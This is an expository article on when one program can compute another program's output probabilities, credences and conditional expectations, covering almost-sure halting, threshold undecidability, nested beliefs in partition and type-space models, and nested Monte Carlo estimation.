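# When one program can compute the probabilities and conditional expectations of another

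## What it means for one program to compute another's probabilities

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which numbers and functions a program can calculate given unlimited time and memory. Its best-known results concern programs that do the same thing on every run. A program that flips coins may print different things on different runs, so it has some probability of printing 1, of printing 0, and perhaps of never finishing. The program's text determines these probabilities, so we can ask whether a second program could compute them from that text.

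The question comes up mainly in the theory of agents, where philosophers and computer scientists model an agent as a program that assigns probabilities to claims about the world and uses them to act. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* represents an agent's beliefs by a probability function that some program can compute, and ignores limits of time and memory to keep the theory general. When a world contains several such agents, some programs must predict others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the environment it reasons about. The decision theory problems it covers include reasoning about other agents and about environments that contain copies of the agent or trustworthy predictions of it.

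### Output probabilities and credences

In the simplest form of the question, program A receives the complete source code of program B and must return a number that B's probabilities determine. That number could be, for example, an output probability, which is how often B's runs end in a certain way, or a credence, which is a probability that B itself computes for an event. Suppose B is a weather program. One of its routines calculates the probability of rain tomorrow and returns 7/10, which is a credence. Another flips coins and prints "umbrella" one time in five, whatever the forecast, so the output probability of "umbrella" is 1/5.

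Credences are easier to obtain. A finds the routine in B's code that computes the credence and runs it, and if the routine finishes, A has the number. If the routine flips coins, so that B reports 0.7 on one run and 0.6 on another, the report is another random output, and A has to compute output probabilities instead. If B's credence depends on a barometer reading that A has not seen, the source code gives A only a function from readings to credences. A can then at best assign probabilities to the possible values of B's credence, as it would for any other unknown quantity.

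A program that can compute a credence p can also print 1 with probability p. It treats its coin flips as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and prints 1 once the digits show that the number is below p, or 0 once they show that it is above. The comparison goes on forever only if the random number equals p exactly, which has probability 0. Computing p from a program that prints 1 with probability p takes more work and does not always succeed.

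### Coins, halting and missing probability

A probabilistic program is a program that can read random coin flips. Formally, it is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a supply of fair random bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a set of lecture notes, equivalently describes it as a program in an ordinary programming language with one extra command that sets a variable to 0 or 1 at random. If we imagine that an infinite sequence of coin flips is fixed before a probabilistic program B starts, that sequence determines everything B does. The probability that B outputs 1 is then the probability that a random sequence makes B halt and print 1.

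B halts almost surely if it stops with probability 1 over its coin flips. Some runs may never stop, provided their total probability is 0. For example, "flip until heads comes up" halts almost surely, even though an endless row of tails would keep it going. By contrast, a program that stops on every coin sequence has a fixed upper limit on its running time, a fact that *Around Kolmogorov complexity* sets as an exercise. If the limit is N steps, the program reads at most N coins, so each of its output probabilities is a fraction with denominator 2ᴺ. A program that produces an output with probability 1/3 must therefore have some coin sequence on which it never stops.

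When B has a positive chance of never halting, its output probabilities add up to less than 1. For example, if a program flips a fair coin, prints 1 on heads and loops forever on tails, its output probabilities add up to 1/2. A semimeasure is like a probability measure except that its total may be less than 1. For programs that produce a sequence bit by bit, a semimeasure ν gives each finite string x a number ν(x) that is at least ν(x0) + ν(x1), and the difference is the chance that the program outputs x and then no further bit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) builds such a ν from a program that samples the next bit given the bits so far, by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the bits in the string. If the program halts almost surely after every history, ν is a probability measure.

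### When B halts almost surely

A cannot always print the exact value of a probability, since 1/3 has no finite decimal expansion and many probabilities are not fractions at all. By the usual standard, a real number is computable if some program can approximate it to within any requested error. For example, given n, the program might return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number. π is computable because known algorithms produce as many of its digits as anyone requests, with a guarantee on the remaining error. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses "estimable" instead, on the grounds that "computable" is ambiguous.

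If B halts almost surely, every one of its output probabilities is computable, and the method is brute force. A small example has all the parts. B reads two coins. On 00 it prints 1, on 01 or 10 it prints 0, and on 11 it throws the result away and reads two new coins. After one round B has printed 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/2, and the remaining 1/4 is undecided. Whatever B goes on to do with that quarter, the probability of 1 must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. After two rounds it must lie between 5/16 and 6/16, after three between 21/64 and 22/64. In general, after n rounds the lower bound is

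1/4 + 1/16 + … + 4⁻ⁿ = (1 − 4⁻ⁿ)/3,

and the upper bound is that plus the undecided mass, 4⁻ⁿ. Both close in on 1/3. For an error below one in a thousand, five rounds suffice.

For an arbitrary B, program A works through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At stage n it simulates B for n steps on each of the 2ⁿ coin strings of length n, which is enough because B cannot read more than n coins in n steps. The share of strings on which B has printed 1 is a lower bound on the output probability. Adding the share on which B has not yet halted gives an upper bound. Because B halts almost surely, this second share shrinks towards 0, so A eventually reaches a stage where it is smaller than the requested error and stops there, without needing to estimate in advance how fast it shrinks.

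The error may shrink slowly. For example, if B flips a fair coin until heads outnumber tails by one, it halts almost surely, but the probability that it is still running after n flips falls only like √(2/(πn)). Reducing the error to 0.01 therefore takes about 6,400 flips, and B's expected running time is infinite. B's probabilities are still computable, because computability puts no limit on time, but computing them may not be practical.

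Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, automated essentially this procedure. Their tool, Diabolo, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, takes the probability from the finished runs as the lower bound, and adds the residual mass for the upper bound. One of their examples throws a die until it shows 6 and aborts at the first odd number. After three unrollings, the residual mass is 1/9 and the chance of an abort lies between 2/3 and 7/9; the exact value is 3/4. They prove that the bounds are correct for every program in their language and converge if the program halts almost surely.

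A small undecided mass guarantees a small error for probabilities and for averages of quantities with known bounds, but not for averages that rare events can dominate. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) constructs an example from any ordinary program Q. The new program draws two numbers i and k by coin flips, with probabilities 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ and 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. It then simulates Q on its i-th input and pays out 2ᵏ⁺¹ if Q halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. The new program halts almost surely, so all its output probabilities are computable. But the payment of 2ᵏ⁺¹ cancels the probability of drawing k, so the expected payment equals the probability that Q halts on a randomly drawn input. No program can compute that number for every Q, because the halting problem is undecidable.

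### Self-reference and the halting problem

The quickest proof of that last claim uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938. For any program F that takes two inputs, there is a program e that does, on every input x, exactly what F does on the pair (e, x), and one can construct e from F mechanically. In programming terms, any program may contain the line "let s be my own source code". The construction uses the same trick as programs that print themselves. One half of the text quotes the other half, and the other half uses the quotation twice, once as instructions and once as quoted text. The construction also works for programs that flip coins, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses it for probabilistic machines. The same method allows two programs to each contain the other's text.

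Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, uses the theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program accepts its input. The same argument works for halting. Suppose a program D correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. We can then write a program N that obtains its own source code and runs D on it. N loops forever if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong about N in either case, so D cannot exist.

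### When B may fail to halt

If B has some chance of running forever, A can still simulate B on all coin strings, and the lower bounds still rise to the true value. But A loses the upper bound, because the undecided share no longer shrinks to 0 and the simulation can't distinguish runs that will never halt from runs that have not halted yet. A number is lower semicomputable if some program lists increasing lower bounds that converge to it; it need not give their error. Output probabilities are always lower semicomputable, but nothing stronger is guaranteed in general, because *Around Kolmogorov complexity* proves that every lower semicomputable list of non-negative numbers with a total of at most 1 is the list of output probabilities of some probabilistic program.

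For example, suppose all ordinary programs without input are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. B flips a coin until the first heads, which arrives on flip k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, then runs program k and prints 1 if it halts. The probability h that B prints 1 is the sum of the weights 2⁻ᵏ of all the programs that halt. It is lower semicomputable, because we can run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it halts. But it is not computable. Suppose A could return, for any k, a value a within w/4 of h, where w = 2⁻ᵏ is the weight of program k. We could then run all the programs in parallel until the accumulated weight exceeds a − w/2, which must happen because the total approaches h and h is at least a − w/4. At that point, less than 3w/4 of weight remains to be added. Program k has weight w, so if it has not halted by then, it never will. We could therefore use A to solve the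 halting problem, which is impossible.

A weaker failure occurs when B ignores its coins, runs an ordinary program Q, and prints 1 if Q finishes. B's probability of printing 1 is then either 1 or 0, and both numbers are computable, but no single A returns the right one for every Q. The failure with h is stronger because even an A written for that one B, with any finite amount of helpful information built in, must fail.

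Limit computability is a weaker condition than lower semicomputability. A number is limit-computable if some program lists guesses that converge to it, even if the error is unknown at every stage. For example, the chance 1 − h that the program drawn by B runs forever is limit-computable, because subtracting the running total for h from 1 gives guesses that converge from above. But 1 − h is not lower semicomputable. If it were, A would have converging bounds on h from both sides and could compute h, which is impossible. Other limit-computable numbers have guesses that move in both directions. If B prints 1 with probability p₁ and 0 with probability p₀, the share of its halting runs that end in 1 is p₁/(p₀ + p₁). As A's estimates of p₀ and p₁ increase, its estimate of this quotient can rise and fall any number of times. Similarly, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that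 some semimeasures are lower semicomputable although their conditional probabilities, which predict the next bit, are not.

The levels are nested. If A can approximate a number with known error, it can produce rising lower bounds by subtracting the error from each approximation and keeping the largest result so far. Rising lower bounds are already a list of converging guesses. The levels differ in what a partial computation establishes. Stopping early gives an interval containing the number if it is computable, but only a lower bound if it is lower semicomputable. If the number is merely limit-computable, the current guess implies nothing about its true value.

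A can sometimes find a missing upper bound from the total probability. If A is given that p₀ + p₁ = 1, it can subtract each lower bound on p₀ from 1 to get an upper bound on p₁. *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) applies this to sequences to show that any lower semicomputable semimeasure that loses no mass at any string is computable. The total need not be 1. If A is given that B halts with probability exactly 1/2, it can subtract from 1/2 instead. Without the total, A can't calculate the upper bounds this way.

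### Whether B halts almost surely

No program can decide for every B whether B halts almost surely, so A cannot always check this before it starts. An ordinary program, which ignores its coins, halts almost surely exactly when it halts, so the problem is at least as hard as the halting problem. Kaminski and Katoen show that it is strictly harder. From an ordinary program Q they build a probabilistic program that picks one of Q's inputs at random, with a positive chance for each, and runs Q on it. If Q fails to halt on even one input, the new program runs forever with positive probability. The new program therefore halts almost surely exactly when Q halts on all its inputs, and no program could decide that for every Q even if it could look up the answer to every ordinary halting question.

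"B halts on this coin string" means that B halts at some stage, so a simulation that reaches that stage confirms it. "B halts almost surely" means that for every positive error, the probability that B is still running eventually drops below that error. No finite simulation can confirm or refute this for every error at once. As a result, no program can list exactly the probabilistic programs that halt almost surely, or exactly those that don't. Whether a program's expected running time is finite is also undecidable.

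We can often prove that a particular B halts almost surely. In the two-coin program, each round ends the run with probability 3/4, whatever came before, and any program with a similar fixed chance of stopping within a fixed number of steps halts almost surely. But someone has to supply the proof or build B so that it halts almost surely. If A relies on this assumption and it is false, A won't return a wrong number, but it will return nothing when the allowed error is small enough.

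### Questions about thresholds

Suppose now that B halts almost surely, so its output probability p is computable. An agent often needs less information than the value of p. To choose between two bets, for example, it may only need to know whether p is above or below 1/2. Answering this threshold question is in one respect harder than computing p, although it looks easier.

Émile Borel saw the difficulty around 1912, before anyone had a formal definition of an algorithm. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) quotes his observation that if two computable numbers differ, computing both precisely enough will show it, but that in general one does not know beforehand whether they do. For the two-coin program, two rounds are enough to show that the probability of printing 1 is above 0.3, since the lower bound is then 5/16. Showing that it is above 0.33 takes four rounds. No number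 of rounds can settle whether it is above 1/3, because the probability is exactly 1/3, and after every round the lower bound is a little under that value and the upper bound a little over.

Summing the geometric series proves that the probability is exactly 1/3, but no A can find such a proof every time it needs one. For any ordinary program Q, let B flip a coin and print 1 on heads. On tails, B keeps flipping until the next heads, which takes some number k of flips, and then simulates Q for k steps. It prints 1 if Q halts at exactly step k, and 0 otherwise. B halts almost surely, and it prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2 if Q never halts and slightly more than 1/2 if Q halts. An A that settled every threshold question about computable probabilities would therefore decide which programs halt, which no program can do.

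The obstacle also affects how a number can be written down. Alan Turing's 1936 paper defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can print, and he published a correction the next year. If the approximations to a number between 0 and 1 begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, its first binary digit depends on whether a later approximation moves just above or just below 1/2, so printing that digit amounts to answering a threshold question. Avigad and Brattka point out that every computable number nevertheless has computable digits. But there is no general method for turning approximations into digits, and a program that must handle any B it receives needs one.

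A can always answer an approximate version of the question. For a tolerance δ, it computes p to within δ/2 and reports "p is above 1/2 − δ" if the approximation is at least 1/2, and "p is below 1/2 + δ" otherwise. The report is always true. When p lies within δ of 1/2, both statements are true, and the one A reports depends on the approximation it reached, so A can give different answers for two programs with the same output probability but different source code. Making the answer depend on p alone would not help, because computable functions on the real numbers are continuous, as Borel also remarked, and a continuous function that takes only the values "above" and "below" must be constant. A rule that always finishes and switches from one action to another as B's probability passes 1/2 must therefore depend, somewhere near 1/2, on something other than that probability.

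## One agent's probability as a quantity another agent is uncertain about

When B's credence in rain depends on a barometer that A has not read, A needs a model that covers the weather, the barometer and B's credence together. The standard model, from game theory and the logic of knowledge, treats B's credence as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on how the world turns out.

### The partition model

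The model starts from a set Ω of possible worlds. Each world is a full description of whatever matters, including what each agent has seen. The agents share a prior P, a probability distribution over Ω that represents their beliefs before they saw anything. Each agent also has a partition, which divides Ω into non-overlapping information cells. Two worlds lie in the same cell of Ann's partition if she would have the same information in both. If a(ω) is the cell of Ann's that contains the world ω, her credence in an event R at ω is

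Pₐ(R)(ω) = P(R | a(ω)) = P(R ∩ a(ω)) / P(a(ω)).

This number, Ann's credence in R, is a random variable that is constant on each of her cells. The set of worlds where Ann's credence in R is below 1/4 is therefore an event, and Bob can assign it a credence by the same formula, using his own cells. Ann can then assign a credence to events about Bob's credence, and this can continue to any level.

Ordinary conditioning discards the worlds that the evidence rules out. Madsen (2015) explains in *On the Consistency of Approximate Multi-agent Probability Theory* that this doesn't work with several agents, because Bob may still consider a world possible after Ann has ruled it out. A partition instead keeps every world and records only which ones an agent can tell apart.

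Ann must also know Bob's partition, or she can't work out what he would believe in each world. *The Complexity of Agreement* justifies this assumption by including the agents' mental states in the description of a world. A world that specifies what Bob has seen also fixes which worlds he considers possible. Aaronson admits that if each agent's brain stores n bits, an agent would seem to need more than n bits to reason about all the states that both brains could be in. He leaves this difficulty unresolved, but remarks that only a small part of either brain is likely to be relevant to any one topic.

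An agent's choices, like its credences, can depend only on its cell, and this is easy to get wrong in code. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has gone to. A programmer might draw a bar for Ali, draw a bar for Zoe, and give extra weight to the outcomes in which the two match. The program then gives a probability near 1 that they meet, because the weighting lets Zoe's choice depend on where Ali actually is. The paper's language, memo, attaches every choice and belief to a named agent and will not run the corresponding program.

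### Ann, Bob and the aces

Madsen illustrates the model with cards. Ann and Bob each draw five cards from a standard deck and look only at their own hands. For questions about aces, a world is a pair (x, y), where x is the number of aces Ann holds and y is the number Bob holds. Each of Ann's cells contains all the worlds with a given x, and each of Bob's cells contains all the worlds with a given y.

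Suppose Ann holds two aces. The other two are among the 47 cards she has not seen, five of which are Bob's. They can occupy 47 × 46 = 2,162 ordered pairs of places, and Bob has exactly one ace in 2 × 5 × 42 = 420 of these. Ann's credence that Bob has exactly one ace is therefore 420/2,162, or 19.4%. The second column of the table gives this credence for each hand she could hold. The third column gives Bob's credence that Ann's credence is below 25%.

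| Aces in the agent's own hand | Ann's credence that Bob has exactly one ace | Bob's credence that Ann's credence is below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2% | 5.07% |
| 1 | 26.5% | 2.65% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.93% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Ann's credence is below 25% exactly when she holds at least two aces, so Bob needs only the probability of that event within his cell. If he holds one ace, the other three can occupy 47 × 46 × 45 = 97,290 ordered triples of places. Exactly two of them are in Ann's hand in 3 × 5 × 4 × 42 = 2,520 cases, and all three are in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. His credence is therefore 2,580/97,290, or about 2.65%. Madsen's article mistakenly prints 26.5% here, although its own formula gives 2.65%. If Bob holds three aces, his credence is 0, because Ann then has at most one ace and her credence is 32.2% or 26.5%.

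At a third level, Ann has credences about Bob's figure in the last column. That figure exceeds 3% only if he has no aces. If Ann holds two aces, her credence that it exceeds 3% therefore equals her credence that he has none, which is (42 × 41)/2,162, or 79.6%.

When there are finitely many worlds and every prior probability is a fraction, every credence at every level is also a fraction, which a program can compute exactly by adding and dividing and then compare with 25%. The undecidable threshold questions of the previous section do not arise here, because they concern numbers that a program can only approximate.

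Each further level of nesting takes only one more pass through the list of worlds, but that list can be too long to process. If n yes-or-no facts describe a world, the list can have up to 2ⁿ entries, and Aaronson notes that n = 10,000 is already hopeless. The list also grows as agents continue to observe and act. Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, study cases such as a game with a tiger behind one of two doors. One agent hears the tiger and can send signals, while the other can only open doors. The second agent can learn from a signal only by tracking what the first believes. Their algorithm stores probabilities for the histories each agent may have had, and can compute nested beliefs of any depth from them. In the worst case the number of histories grows exponentially with time, although in several of their problems it stays constant.

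### Type spaces

A full account of Ann's beliefs would list her credences about the cards, her credences about Bob's credences about the cards, and so on without end. Game theorists call such a list a belief hierarchy. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi 2007) recounts that John Harsanyi introduced type spaces to represent belief hierarchies compactly. Each player has a set of possible types, and a belief map gives each type a probability distribution over the outside facts and the other player's type. Ann's type therefore fixes her credences about the facts and about Bob's type. Each of Bob's types fixes his credences in the same way, so Ann's type also fixes her credences about his credences, and so on at every level. In the card game, a player's type is the number of aces in hand, and five types for each player generate the whole hierarchy.

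Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that if the set of outside facts has some minimal mathematical structure, a single universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy, meaning every hierarchy whose levels do not contradict one another. The framework assumes that players know their own types, that the belief maps are common knowledge, and that all players reason about one another through infinitely many levels. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* drops the last assumption and allows players whose hierarchies stop at some level. In this setting, every hierarchy still corresponds to a type, but no single type space contains all the others.

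A type space is complete if every possible belief about the facts and the other player's type belongs to some type. A complete type space can still leave out some hierarchies, as in a counterexample by Friedenberg and Keisler that De Vito (2023) cites in *Complete conditional type structures*. De Vito proves that this can't happen if the type sets are compact and the belief maps are continuous.

Most hierarchies in the universal space cannot be computed by any program. Ann's credence in a single fact can be any real number between 0 and 1, so there are uncountably many hierarchies, but there are only countably many programs. Exact calculation, as in the card example, works when the type space has finitely many types and facts and its probabilities are fractions. If the belief maps give numbers that a program can only approximate, questions such as "is Ann's credence below 25%?" can again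 be undecidable.

### Estimating nested credences by sampling

When there are too many worlds to list, a program can draw some at random and count. Suppose it draws n independent worlds from Ann's cell, with the probabilities she gives them, and finds that R holds in a fraction p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ misses her credence p by more than ε:

Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

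The bound holds for every p and any number of worlds. About 18,500 draws are enough to come within one percentage point at least 95% of the time.

*Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) uses random programs that run other random programs to model agents that reason about one another. The programs are written in Church, a language whose programs draw samples and have no direct access to probabilities. Madsen asked what happens if such a system uses sample frequencies to estimate a second-order probability, such as the probability that Ann's credence in R is below 1/2.

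Let Ann have no information, so that her credence p is the same in every world. Then "p is below 1/2" is true in all worlds or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0. The estimate is also 1 or 0, depending on whether p̂ is below 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, the right answer is 0, but p̂ falls below 1/2 about half the time. With 100 draws the estimate is wrong 46% of the time, and with 10,000 draws 49.6%. (The rate is a little under half because a tie counts as a right answer, and ties become rarer as the sample grows.)

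If p differs from 1/2 by a gap g, the chance of error after n draws is at most exp(−2ng²), which shrinks to 0 as n grows. But for a gap of 0.001, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 1% only after about 2.3 million draws, and no fixed number of draws is enough for every p.

A program could instead keep sampling until a confidence interval around p̂ excludes 1/2. Madsen points out that if p equals 1/2, this may go on forever, because the interval keeps containing 1/2 and the program has no way to determine whether p equals 1/2 or the sample is still too small. This happens only if the intervals are valid at all sample sizes at once. An ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after every draw, will eventually exclude 1/2 by chance, and the program will stop with an unfounded answer.

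The failure in Madsen's example requires a credence that has a positive probability of lying exactly on the threshold, so Madsen's conclusion that estimating second-order probabilities is a completely different problem from estimating first-order ones is too strong. In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) proved a form of convergence for estimates in which each of N outer draws requires its own M inner draws. It holds whenever the average error caused by noise in the inner estimates vanishes as M grows. A threshold satisfies this condition if the credence has probability 0 of equalling it. That probability is 1 in Madsen's example but 0 in the card game, where the credence closest to the 25% threshold is 26.5%. With about 9,600 draws, the estimate of that credence falls on the wrong side of the threshold less than 1% of the time.

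Nested sampling has problems even without thresholds. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, found that existing systems implicitly kept the number of inner draws fixed, which leaves an error that no number of outer draws removes. Deeper nesting also requires many more draws, whereas it adds little work to the exact calculation. With D levels of nesting and smooth functions at each level, the best rate that Rainforth and colleagues prove for the mean squared error is T^(−2/(D+2)), where T is the total number of draws. At that rate, reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many draws without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one level, and 100,000 times as many with three. When the outer quantity has only a few possible values, as Ann's number of aces does, they show that the program can avoid this slowdown by making one inner estimate for each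 value and reusing it.

### Sampling error in a coordination game

In Madsen's other example, agents act on their estimates. Ann and Bob want to meet at one of two bars and have no reason to prefer either. Ann simulates Bob's choice by flipping a fair coin several times. If she maximises her chance of meeting him, she goes to whichever bar came up more often, however small the difference.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman's agents maximise softly, which means they are more likely to choose a better option but not certain to. A common rule makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Chandra and colleagues use this rule for Zoe and give a meeting a utility of 10. If Ann uses the same numbers and believes that Bob will choose the first bar with probability q, she chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10(2q − 1))). If she takes q from a sample in which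 Bob chose the first bar 51% of the time, she chooses it with probability 55%. If Bob expects that of Ann and applies the same rule, he chooses the first bar with probability 73%. If Ann in turn expects that of Bob, her probability rises to 99%. Madsen's illustrative figures are similar, going from 51% to 55% to 70%.

If the sample had leaned slightly the other way, the same reasoning would have ended at 99% for the second bar. Two agents who reason like this from separate samples meet about half the time, although each calculates that they almost certainly will. An exact calculation starts from q = 1/2 and returns 1/2 at every layer. Agents who use it still meet only half the time, but they correctly calculate the probability of meeting as 1/2.

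The same amplification helps the agents coordinate when the lean is real and both start from it. Kjellerstrand, in *Schelling coordination game in Picat*, ran a version of Stuhlmüller and Goodman's game in which each agent starts with a 60% lean towards the same bar. The probability of choosing that bar rises to 78% at recursion depth 1 and 89% at depth 2. A lean caused by sampling error exists only in one agent's sample, so amplifying it doesn't help the agents coordinate.

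Whether enough layers produce false confidence by themselves, as Madsen suggests, depends on how soft the rule is. If a meeting has utility u, each layer multiplies a small deviation from 1/2 by u/2. When u is below 2, the deviation shrinks towards zero as layers are added. When u is 10, it grows up to fivefold per layer, or up to 625-fold over four layers. Even then, a large enough first sample brings the result arbitrarily close to 1/2, because the soft rule is continuous. By Hoeffding's bound, nearly 300 million draws are enough to keep the error below five percentage points after four layers, with 95% confidence. If the agent instead maximises strictly, no number of draws is enough.

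### Smoothing the threshold

The problem comes from the jump at the threshold t, where the value assigned to a credence drops from 1 to 0. A program can fix this by replacing the jump with a slope, so that the value is 1 for credences up to t − w, falls linearly to 0 at t + w, and stays at 0 above that. An error of ε in the credence then changes the result by at most ε/(2w), and sampling converges even when the credence equals t.

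The smoothed value is still a probability, namely the probability that the credence lies below a threshold drawn at random between t − w and t + w. Bob's smoothed answer about Ann therefore lies between his credence that her credence is below t − w and his credence that it is below t + w. Credences outside the band count as before.

But Bob no longer has the answer to his original question. In the card game, let the slope run from 20% to 30%. When Ann has one ace, her credence is 26.5%, which now counts as about a third of a case below the threshold. If Bob has one ace, his answer rises from 2.65% to 11.8%. A slope from 24% to 26% leaves it at 2.65%, because none of Ann's possible credences falls in that range. To choose a safe width, Bob must know how close the credences come to the threshold, and a narrower slope needs more draws. If Ann's credence has a positive probability of being exactly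 t, no width gives the right answer, because the slope always counts that case as one half.

Aaronson used smoothing to let agents with limited computing power imitate ideal ones in a conversation. The agents take turns announcing their current expectation of some quantity between 0 and 1. If the message depends on which side of a cutoff the expectation lies on, choosing correctly may take exponentially many evaluations of that quantity, a problem Aaronson calls a "knife-edge". To avoid this, each agent rounds its expectation and adds random noise before announcing it, so that a small error in the expectation only slightly changes the probability of each message.

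Most of the original result still holds. The agents come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 1/(δε²) messages if announcements are exact, and 2/(δε²) messages are enough if they are noisy. A noisy message doesn't split the listener's cells cleanly, so the listener has to reweight worlds rather than just rule some out. The simulation is far from practical. For ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson's bound on the work exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ subroutine calls. The bound is so large because the agents can sample only from the cells they started with, so to take a message into account, they have to draw a huge number of worlds and keep the few that fit it.

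## When a program can compute a conditional expectation

Aaronson's agents condition on a message by drawing many worlds and keeping only those that fit it. The average of a quantity V over the worlds they keep approximates its conditional expectation, E[V | message]. A conditional probability is the special case in which V is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. Whether a program can compute a conditional expectation to within any requested error depends mostly on the condition. This is easiest when the condition has positive probability and the program can check whether it holds. It is harder when the program can confirm the condition but never rule it out, and often impossible when the condition fixes the exact value of a continuous quantity.

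### Conditions that a program can check

Let C be the condition and R the event of interest, and suppose A has tests for both that halt almost surely on a randomly drawn world. P(C) and P(R ∩ C) are then output probabilities of programs that halt almost surely, so A can compute them by brute force. Their quotient is

P(R | C) = P(R ∩ C) / P(C).

Before dividing, A must find a positive lower bound on P(C), because a small error in a denominator near zero can cause a large error in the quotient. A therefore approximates P(C) to within 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, until the approximation is larger than its possible error. Subtracting that possible error from the approximation gives a positive lower bound c. If P(C) is positive, the search ends at the latest when the possible error falls below P(C)/2. To get the quotient to within δ, A then computes the numerator and the denominator to within cδ/4.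 For example, if c is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, A computes both to within 0.0000025.

If P(C) is 0, the search never ends, and A cannot in general determine beforehand whether P(C) is 0, since that would answer a threshold question. An agent that conditions on an action it is certain not to take has the same problem.

A can also use rejection sampling, drawing worlds until one satisfies C and then checking whether R holds in it. This takes 1/P(C) draws on average and halts almost surely, and R holds in the accepted world with probability P(R | C). Neither method is always practical. Ackerman, Freer and Roy point out in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that conditioning can be infeasible even with finitely many worlds. For example, C might be the condition that a one-way function has a particular output. Such a function is easy to compute but, cryptographers assume, hard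 to invert, so drawing a random input that satisfies C is hard too.

The same division gives conditional expectations. If V is computable and has known bounds, A computes the average of V over all worlds by brute force, counting V as 0 where C fails, and divides the result by P(C).

If V is non-negative but has no upper bound, A can still compute increasing lower bounds on the numerator, so the conditional expectation is lower semicomputable, but it may not be computable. Kaminski and Katoen's program, which returns 2ᵏ⁺¹ when an ordinary program halts after exactly k steps, illustrates both cases. Given that k is at most 10, the output is at most 2,048 and its expectation is computable. Given that k is above 10, the expectation can't be computable for every choice of the ordinary program, because A could then combine the two conditional expectations into the unconditional one, which is not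 always computable. If V can also be negative, the conditional expectation is a difference of two lower semicomputable numbers. A's approximations can then rise or fall, and the conditional expectation is only limit-computable, provided that both numbers are finite.

Extra information about V can restore computability. If V is non-negative and A can compute its overall mean, A can subtract from that mean lower bounds on the part from worlds outside C, which gives upper bounds on the part from worlds inside C. A bound K on the mean of V² also works, because worlds where V exceeds a cutoff M contribute at most K/M to the mean. With K = 100, ignoring values above 10,000 changes the numerator by at most 0.01.

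### Conditions that a program can only confirm

Suppose A draws one of the ordinary programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, choosing program n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and conditions on the chosen program halting. A can confirm that the program halts by running it, but may never be able to refute it. This event has probability h, the uncomputable number from the first section. If program n halts, its conditional probability is 2⁻ⁿ/h, which is at least 2⁻ⁿ because h is at most 1. If program n runs forever, its conditional probability is 0.

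If a program could compute these conditional probabilities, we could use it to compute the one for program n to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. The result would be at least three quarters of 2⁻ⁿ if program n halts, and at most one quarter of 2⁻ⁿ if it doesn't. Comparing the result with half of 2⁻ⁿ would therefore decide whether program n halts, which no program can do for every n.

Rejection sampling fails here as well. If A draws a program that never halts, A runs forever. It could instead draw many programs, run them in parallel and accept the first one that halts, but this favours programs that halt quickly. No other sampler works, because one that halted almost surely could be used to compute the conditional probabilities by brute force, and they are uncomputable.

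The conditional probabilities are limit-computable. A can run all the programs for t steps and condition on "the program halts within t steps", which it can check. As t grows, A's estimate of the conditional probability of program n stays at 0 until that program halts, then jumps up, then falls as other programs halt and the probability is divided among more of them. Estimates of the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor, a mixture of the predictions of all programs, rise and fall in a similar way.

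A can avoid this difficulty if it can compute P(C), the probability of the condition. For any event R that A can check, P(R and C) and P(not R and C) add up to P(C), so A can find the missing upper bounds by subtraction, as it did for output probabilities with a known total.

### The exact value of a continuous quantity

If X is a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, each exact value x usually has probability 0, so the quotient P(R ∩ C)/P(C) becomes 0/0. The condition may not even determine an answer. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Morrisett and Spitters, 2018) discusses a classic example in which X and Y are independent draws from the standard normal distribution and someone learns that X = Y. The expected value of Y² is 1/2 if they measured the difference X − Y and found 0, but 1 if they measured the ratio Y/X and found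 1. The points with a difference close to 0 form a strip of constant width, while the points with a ratio close to 1 form a wedge that widens away from the origin, which gives more weight to values of Y far from 0.

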